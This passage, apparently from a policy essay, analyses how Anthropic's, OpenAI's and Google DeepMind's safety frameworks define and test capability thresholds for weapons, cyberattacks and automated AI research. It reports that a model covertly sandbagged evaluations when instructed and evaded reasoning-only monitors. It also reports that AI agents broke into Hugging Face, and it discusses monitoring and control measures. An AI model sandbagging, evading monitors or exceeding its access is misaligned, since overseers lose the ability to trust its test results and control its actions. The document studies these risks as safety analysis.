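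| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | Extend those protections to more uses; warn policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on the AI, extensive access, and some capacity to act independently and deceive | Monitor the AI and report on the risk |
| Automated research | Full replacement of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubled pace of progress | Log all critical development work; improve security |

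Crossing any one of these thresholds calls for action, so the list works like a one-of-four rule. Unlike a simple count, however, it keeps track of which ability triggered the action, because each threshold has its own safeguards. Logging development work would do little about a customer who wants to make a weapon, and filtering customers' questions would do little about an AI that sabotages research inside the company.

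The misalignment threshold also depends on how people use a model. If one company lets a model train its successor and another uses the same model to draft emails, only the first might cross the threshold. No list of laboratory tasks would distinguish between the two companies, because they use the same model.

### Replacement or acceleration

The automated-research threshold has an either/or structure, as does a threshold in OpenAI's policy. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if three conditions hold together:

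- AI capabilities overall are improving at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

With replacement as a fourth condition, there are 16 possible profiles. Either replacement alone or all three acceleration conditions together are enough to meet the threshold, so nine profiles meet it, eight with replacement and one without. No k-of-four rule selects the same nine. The closest rules, two of four and three of four, each misclassify four profiles. "Two of four" would miss a model that could replace every researcher but had not yet affected the pace. It would also raise a false alarm if the pace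 doubled, and looked set to rise further, only because the company kept buying more chips.

The acceleration route also covers a danger that the replacement route would not. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes AI systems that write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose the direction of research. These systems would not replace the whole research staff, but they could still speed up progress enormously.

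The doubling requires much more than twice the usual yearly improvement. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make training three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

If computing still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold (3 × 27). That is three years' worth of better methods in a single year. If AI only doubled the pace at which methods improve, they would improve ninefold and the total would be 27-fold, so overall progress would be only one and a half times as fast as normal.

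Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 because readers of version 3.0 had noticed that compressing two years into one could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. It called the change minor, but the threshold was now much harder to reach than it would have seemed to anyone who had assumed the other meaning.

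The July revision also dealt with a case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose researchers are running out of easy ideas, so that progress without AI would fall to half its former pace, and AI tools make up the difference. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown could keep cancelling out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still.

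That is a sensible definition of runaway progress, but in this example AI already accounts for half of the pace of progress, and it would be useful to know whether anyone is checking its work. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, might be sensible, and admits that the current one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Passing the tests in biology

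The threshold for novel weapons has several conditions, and all of them must be met. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and asks whether the model could stand in for the scarce specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. There may be only a few hundred such specialists in the world. The team must be able to get all the way from design to use of a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, but the model need not do every step itself.

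This definition identifies the bottleneck and accounts for human accomplices, who can do the steps the model fails. But nobody can safely test the whole sequence, so Anthropic has to use less direct evidence to infer whether a model meets the definition.

Anthropic describes the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But it does not consider these passes a strong argument that the risk is high.

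Both statements can be true because easy tests are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. A dangerous model would pass an easy test 99% of the time, and a harmless one would pass it 80% of the time. Failing the test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%, while passing raises it only to about 24%.

Ten such tests that all draw on the same book knowledge are far from independent, and a model that passes the first will probably pass the other nine. Passing all ten would therefore raise the chance to less than the 68% that independent tests would give. A threshold of eight out of ten would look strict but add little to the evidence from one test. The ten might also include no test of the practical skill that holds people back.

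The obvious remedy is to watch people attempt the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this with 153 novices. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. This is good evidence that a model's knowledge does not automatically give beginners practical ability.

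Hong and colleagues' trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. Suppose a trial of this size divides its participants evenly, and 10% of those without AI finish the work. AI would have to raise that figure to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also tested novices, whereas the novel-weapons threshold concerns trained scientists.

The models in the trial were from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Anthropic, which has supported an extensive laboratory trial, also says that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. A laboratory trial measures something closer to the danger than a count of quick tests does, but the count stays up to date while the trial's results describe older models.

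Anthropic's latest judgments on its two weapons thresholds differ. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the threshold for known types of weapon. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A single biology score would have hidden this difference, which matters because each threshold has its own safeguards.

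### Checking a written argument

Critics have complained since 2024 that judgment is harder to check than a number. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, made this objection to version 2.0. Williams and Freund make a related objection to version 3.0, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, which they describe as "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that the exact wording matters less in a policy designed to be flexible.

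Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It writes in version 3.4 that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. In its defence, it says that fixed capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests should settle the matter.

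According to the first Risk Report, from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, meaning that its scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR reviewed the argument and found serious problems with the survey:

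- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced a unanimous "unlikely".
- Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and METR thought that such conversations could push people towards answers that implied less risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.
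- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

The episode supports both sides of the argument. METR could identify specific flaws as a reviewer, and it expected Anthropic to correct its statement about the fifth employee. Nobody could have examined "failed at least 3 out of 5" in that way without the underlying results. However, METR could find the flaws only because Anthropic shared the survey questions and other private material. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it did not do so.

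Going back to the five tasks would not solve the problem, because Anthropic cannot use a test that every new model passes to decide when to act. But it can rely on written arguments and still make some fixed commitments. Before a survey or test, it could say what result would change its conclusion. That would restore some of the constraint a count imposed, without treating every set of three tasks as equally informative.

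Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but grew more positive as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports because these also cover models that Anthropic uses internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. They would also rather a company admit its limits than retain promises it would not honour. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

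### The research threshold in November 2026

The automated-research threshold includes a number, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

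The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's later estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Based on that assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed.

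On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

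Version 3.4 lets Anthropic act on a forecast, since it can "observe or expect" the doubling. This is sensible when the evidence arrives late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards, and it would repeat that mistake if it had to wait for benchmark scores.

A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had already disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

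Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast can also make it unclear when full external review is required. Version 3.4 requires it when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but its newest released model has not, it is unclear which model counts as highly capable. Anthropic's plans for this threshold separately include external review of its findings, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

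Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Under version 3.4, meeting the research threshold does not by itself require such a pause. Anthropic commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead, and otherwise decides for itself whether to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

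## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: one category, or one clause, is enough

OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. The framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It was not built around a task count. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it rated high or lower.

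A high enough rating in one category was enough to hold a model back. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate, so waiting for all of them to rise would be less safe. It gave no formula for combining the ratings, but the highest one was in effect the model's overall score. Of the 256 possible sets of four ratings, 16 allowed release and 81 allowed further development.

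Averaging the category scores would have been misleading. If low counts as 1 and critical as 4, a model that is critical in cybersecurity and low in everything else averages 1.75. A model that is medium in everything averages 2, so it would look more dangerous, even though OpenAI's rules allowed its release.

### Five conditions for being on the list

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took effect in April 2025 and has three categories. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, which had played no part in its decisions, and kept two thresholds in each category. High means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

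| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, **or** completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks **or** the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develops attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, **or** plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
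| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Is a superhuman AI research scientist, **or** speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

Any one of six conditions is enough to reach Critical. In biology and cybersecurity, the alternatives are different routes to harm, but in self-improvement they are two measures of the same danger, which OpenAI calls a leading and a lagging indicator. A developer that overlooks the leading indicator, a superhuman AI scientist, may still notice the lagging one, progress that has become five times as fast.

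Keeping the categories separate preserves information that a total would lose. OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. With two points for Critical and one for High, Astra would score three out of six. Seven profiles have that total. One of them is High in all three categories, which does not trigger the safeguards that Critical requires during development.

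Separating the categories also has a drawback, because dangers can combine. A model that falls just short of High in all three categories meets no threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact. Version 2 deals with one such case, in which a model with strong cyber skills that can also work unsupervised for long periods might get past OpenAI's monitoring and undermine its control of every other risk. If a model is High or Critical in any category and also has this long-range autonomy, version 2 suggests a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

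The "any" rule applies only to abilities that OpenAI has decided to track, and there the rule is conjunctive. A tracked ability must create a risk that meets all five of these conditions:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would be on the scale described above.
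- **Net new:** people could not do the same thing with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once the event has happened.

A risk that meets only four of the five criteria stays off the list, so no level of ability in that area can cross a threshold. This happened to persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 removed the category, and OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because OpenAI still has to do its part even if society must also act.

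Mowshowitz is right about that. The need for a wider response is no reason to stop measuring the ability. OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm but did not address each of the five conditions, so readers cannot tell whether persuasion failed only the severity condition or several of them.

Version 2 also moves self-replication from the main list to a group of "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not given High and Critical thresholds. In the 2023 version, surviving and replicating in the wild was one of three ways to reach critical autonomy. If a model now has this ability, the listed response is to make self-replication a tracked category. That response would be slow, since OpenAI would have to write the threshold after finding the danger.

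### Two ways to be Critical in cybersecurity

The Critical cyber threshold depends on the idea of a zero-day exploit, which is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model meets the threshold in either of two ways:

1. Without human help, it can find such flaws and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels", and it can do so in many critical systems that are in real use and hardened, meaning that their owners have deliberately strengthened them against attack.
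2. It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from beginning to end, "given only a high level desired goal".

A model reaches the threshold by meeting either clause, but it must meet every condition within that clause. In the first clause, the exploits must work, cover the range of severity, affect many systems and need no human help, and the systems must be both hardened and critical.

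A model could satisfy one clause without the other. One model might write excellent exploits but be poor at choosing a victim, moving through the victim's network and staying hidden. Another might get into hardened targets by deceiving employees in some new way, without using any unknown software flaws. The first model needs an attacker to use its exploits, but capable attackers already exist, so it is reasonable to treat its ability as dangerous on its own.

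In 2023 the first clause required exploits "across all software projects". Taken literally, this meant that a single program that the model could not break would have kept it below critical. The later wording, "many", avoids that absurd result but doesn't specify a number or a share.

Suppose OpenAI tests a model on two hardened systems picked at random. A model that can break half of all such systems would succeed on both 25% of the time, and one that can break a quarter would do so 6% of the time. Two successes are therefore weak evidence of the share a model can break. But a quarter of the world's hardened critical systems would ordinarily count as "many", so the small sample matters less than it seems to. Whether the targets are typical matters more, because OpenAI would learn very little about power stations from testing a model on two browsers.

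"All severity levels" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the model must produce minor, serious and very serious exploits, or only that it must be able to produce the worst kind. The second reading makes more sense, since a model that can produce the worst exploits is no safer for missing minor flaws. Even on that reading, OpenAI does not specify whether the model must reach the highest severity in every system it breaks or only in some.

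OpenAI settles these questions by judgment. Before testing, it sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The board can reverse the decision.

### How Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It had not yet found that Astra was Critical, but it immediately tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

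The finding came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave more detail two days later, when the model came out. These are the results that bear most directly on the two clauses:

| Test | Astra's result | Relevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a widely used browser | Succeeded after 29 hours against a build without some of the usual protections, and after 12 more against the official release | First |
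| Attack an operating-system kernel | Went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours | First |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 programs, nearly all with unknown flaws | Broke 10; the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol broke 1 | First |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Solved 86; Sol solved 34 | First |
| CyScenarioBench: 10 long attack tasks | Solved 9 at least once, with an average success rate of 59% | Second, in part |

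The browser and kernel tests are the most convincing. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. They stepped in once, when they realised that the first browser lacked some protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version. This made the target harder and did not help Astra reach it, so the result was still effectively unaided.

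A perfect score on another test, ExploitBench, is much weaker evidence. The test involves exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript, and Astra may have learned about some of them in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by using a different known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

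In tests by Irregular, the security company that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, Astra's successes included unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, which supports "many". But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven is a small sample, so a model able to solve a third of such challenges could still fail all seven, which would happen about 6% of the time if they were independent. The bigger difficulty is that OpenAI counted its browser and kernel as hardened, while Irregular reserved "fully hardened" for something Astra could not break. The framework has no scale of hardness to settle which standard applies.

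### The clause OpenAI did not name

The evidence supports the first clause. OpenAI designed its expert tests to find out whether Astra could develop zero-day exploits against hardened targets by itself, and it could. CyScenarioBench comes closer to testing the second clause, but OpenAI does not report that its targets were hardened or that Astra's strategies were novel. In separate short tests, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% of the time at evading detection, which a long attack on a well-defended company would probably require. The UK AI Security Institute's later tests of whole network attacks address the second clause more directly.

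OpenAI came close to saying this. *Path to Astra* and the system card both quote the two clauses and conclude that Astra meets the threshold, but neither names the clause it meets. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the designation describes only the first clause, saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), uses the same explanation. OpenAI did not say separately whether Astra meets the second clause.

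It should have given one, because Critical is the highest level. If Astra meets only the first clause and a later model can also run entire attacks, the later model will get the same rating. Once a model has met an either-or threshold, only a record of which clauses each model meets can show that the danger has grown.

### Three cyber tests, all required

OpenAI used a different rule for the High threshold. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) placed a new coding model below High in cybersecurity, although the model was stronger than its predecessors. OpenAI considered excellent results on all three of its tests necessary but not sufficient for High.

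Mowshowitz objected in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* that a model that excels at every available test should count as at least High, and that anyone who disagrees needs harder tests. Codex-Max had not quite reached that point, because it still failed the most complex scenario in one of the three tests. On the other two, it scored 76% and 80%, up from 50% and 53% for an earlier Codex model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), from February, explains the reasoning. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills, so it matched a test to each:

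| Skill | Test |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden text |
| Working consistently, to spread damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications |
| Carrying out an attack from beginning to end | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards. This largely answers Mowshowitz, because passing every test was now enough for OpenAI to treat a model as High, even though it did not prove that the model was High.

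Requiring a model to pass all three tests has another weakness. The definition of High has an "or" in it, so automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws is enough by itself. A model that did this very well but could not complete an attack on a simulated network would meet the definition without passing all three tests. OpenAI's study of past incidents only partly justifies the requirement. The attackers in those incidents needed all three skills between them, but a model could supply one skill to people who already have the other two. The three-test rule rests on the less cautious assumption that the model works alone.

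A rule that requires a model to pass every test also depends heavily on the weakest result. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but not High, and later said it lacked the necessary consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associated with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts out of 102. If CVE-Bench decided the classification, luck could easily explain why the two models fell on opposite sides of the High threshold.

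By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench because scores were too close to the maximum. It has not published a rule for how many of its new tests a model must pass to be rated Critical. The browser and kernel tests could provide direct evidence that a model met the first clause, so counting passed tests would have added little.

### Three of four in biology

OpenAI was more lenient about a failed test in biology. It tested Astra on four sets of laboratory questions for the High threshold and set an indicative score for each, based on how well human experts did. Because Astra refuses many dangerous questions, OpenAI calculated the results twice, the second time counting every refusal as correct.

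| Questions about | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |
| **Thresholds passed** | | 2 | 3 |

OpenAI reported that Astra was above three of the four biology thresholds and concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI never set a value of k, so this was a judgment informed by a count, not a three-of-four rule. OpenAI also treats GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, as High, although Luna's published scores pass only two of the four.

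Failing one of three cybersecurity tests kept earlier models below High, but failing one or two of four biology tests did not keep models below that level. The biology approach is more cautious, and it avoids relying on any particular test. That is sensible when OpenAI thinks two of the four may have become too easy to be informative. But an outsider who knows every score cannot predict whether OpenAI will rate a model High.

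OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, clarifies the general policy. It explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. It repeats the two Critical cyber clauses almost word for word. It also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has.

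Ruling out an either-or threshold takes more evidence than meeting one, because a model meets the threshold if any clause is true and is below it only if every clause is false. In biology, OpenAI gave Astra four tests for the Critical threshold, including one on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

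All four tests involve designing something new, so they are mainly relevant to the first biology clause, in which an expert gets help with a novel threat. The second clause covers a model that uses laboratory equipment to make a threat without human help. That threat can be one that already exists, so a model that fails at novel design might still meet the clause. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it wants to monitor, but none of the four tests measures it. Astra may well be far from meeting the second clause, but these four results do not establish that.

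A low score also means less if the model could be underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform covertly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. Astra did this only when instructed, so the finding is not evidence that its biology scores are false, but it weakens any argument that relies on a model having failed a test.

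### Safeguards for Astra

OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards to address both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. For misuse, it aimed to stop people from developing zero-day exploits and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards therefore cover both clauses, whichever one Astra met.

They fit the first clause well. OpenAI blocks large-scale searches for flaws and the development of multi-step exploits unless the user belongs to an access programme for vetted defenders. In its tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the standard settings and 92% with the programme's "Daybreak Blue" access. Astra also resists manipulation better than Sol. Without any outside filters, it refused 91.5% of cyber requests written to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol.

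It is harder to catch someone who divides an exploit into innocent-looking pieces and requests them through several accounts. OpenAI identifies this risk and has widened the scope of its monitoring for high-risk users, but it does not publish how often it catches this.

Restrictions on finding flaws also affect the people who fix them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to close security gaps. The first clause has this drawback because defenders and attackers both begin by searching for flaws. A safeguard against only the capability in the second clause could hinder defenders less, since fixing a flaw seldom requires a complete attack on a network.

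To guard against Astra taking actions nobody requested, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, isolates its training systems more strictly and requires new models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. These measures suit a model that can write its own exploits, whether or not it can plan a whole campaign. But the monitors for customers run while Astra works, so a harmful action can finish before they intervene. OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors that have access only to its reasoning, but a monitor with access to everything caught every attack on a decoy target.

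### What "halt" required

When a model reaches Critical, Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did slow down, partly because of the threshold. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes further pauses for Astra work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Work that met them continued, and OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

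This complied with the framework if the new controls amounted to specifying a Critical standard, because OpenAI could then continue as soon as they were in place. If they were only stronger precautions, it should have stopped. OpenAI concluded from an internal report, which it published in summary, that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The summary is detailed about Astra but does not set a general standard that outsiders could apply to the next model.

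*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities, and complained that the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk without defining how much assurance is sufficient. OpenAI can make its case with one or more of several listed claims, such as that a model resists manipulation or that monitors will catch misuse, and the commentary objected that the framework doesn't specify which of these are needed. The safeguards therefore have the same either-or form as the thresholds. That form is cautious for thresholds because any one of several dangers can raise an alarm, but it is less cautious for safeguards because it makes it easier to declare a model safe.

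The same commentary called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objected to the word "automating", because AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. In biology, it said the threshold left unclear whether High meant helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Both objections still hold. It also said the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high". Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after version 2 appeared, but it may still be too high, since the model that broke into Hugging Face did so without a Critical rating.

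In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra's status still uncertain, it announced that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the old thresholds to Astra. No version 3 seems to have appeared by early December, which leaves the instruction to halt as the framework's only published rule for a model at Critical.

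## Cyber evaluations: counting solved challenges against completing a whole attack

OpenAI's strongest evidence about Astra came from single targets, such as one browser or one operating system. An attack on a company takes more steps, and most of them depend on earlier ones. Evaluators can count how many separate challenges a model solves, let it attempt a whole attack on a simulated network, or estimate its chance of success at each step and combine the estimates. The same model can look harmless on one of these measures and alarming on another.

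Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on four of them and 10% of the time on the fifth. Its average is 74%, and with a pass mark of 50% it passes four steps out of five. But if the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack only about 7% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066

The fifth step is the bottleneck, and the model gains little by improving at anything else.

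| Change to the model | Average | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7% |
| One strong step rises to 100% | 76% | 7% |
| All four strong steps rise to 100% | 82% | 10% |
| The weak step rises to 50% | 82% | 33% |
| The weak step rises to 90% | 90% | 59% |

Raising the four strong steps to 100% brings the average to 82%, and so does raising the weak step to 50%. But the first change adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of a complete attack, while the second adds about 26.

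Assuming independence is safer here than usual. However strongly a model's successes on the steps are correlated, it cannot complete the attack more often than it completes the hardest step, so the true figure is at most 10%.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) relies mainly on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to such harm and defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. In principle, this avoids the main problem with a k-of-n threshold, because a model must have the specific capabilities a path requires rather than any set of the same size.

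The cyber level contains no such set, though. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition describes a risk, and no single test can establish that a model poses it.

Google DeepMind therefore sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold can be based on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches it, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, but if the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

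Part of the evidence is a count of solved challenges. Google DeepMind's key skills benchmark had 50 new challenges from different stages of an attack, including gathering information and avoiding detection. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them.

| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 0 of 12 |

The model succeeded in 16% of 1,270 attempts. Google DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the skills for real operations and could not carry out a complete attack. That conclusion is reasonable, since the model failed every hard challenge and nearly all the medium ones.

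A high count is harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarizes how Google used the benchmark on a later model. The summary lists eight challenges and four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security, which includes avoiding detection. If two challenges tested each skill, a model could solve six of the eight and still fail both operational security challenges. That model would do badly against a company that watches its network, but it would have the same count as a model that failed one challenge in each of two skills.

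The later model crossed the alert threshold, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level for uplift. It also had not reached a separate critical level for autonomous attacks, which version 3.1 no longer lists. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but, in Google's judgment, not the critical level. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, which ConductAtlas quotes, Google continued to deploy safeguards against cyber misuse.

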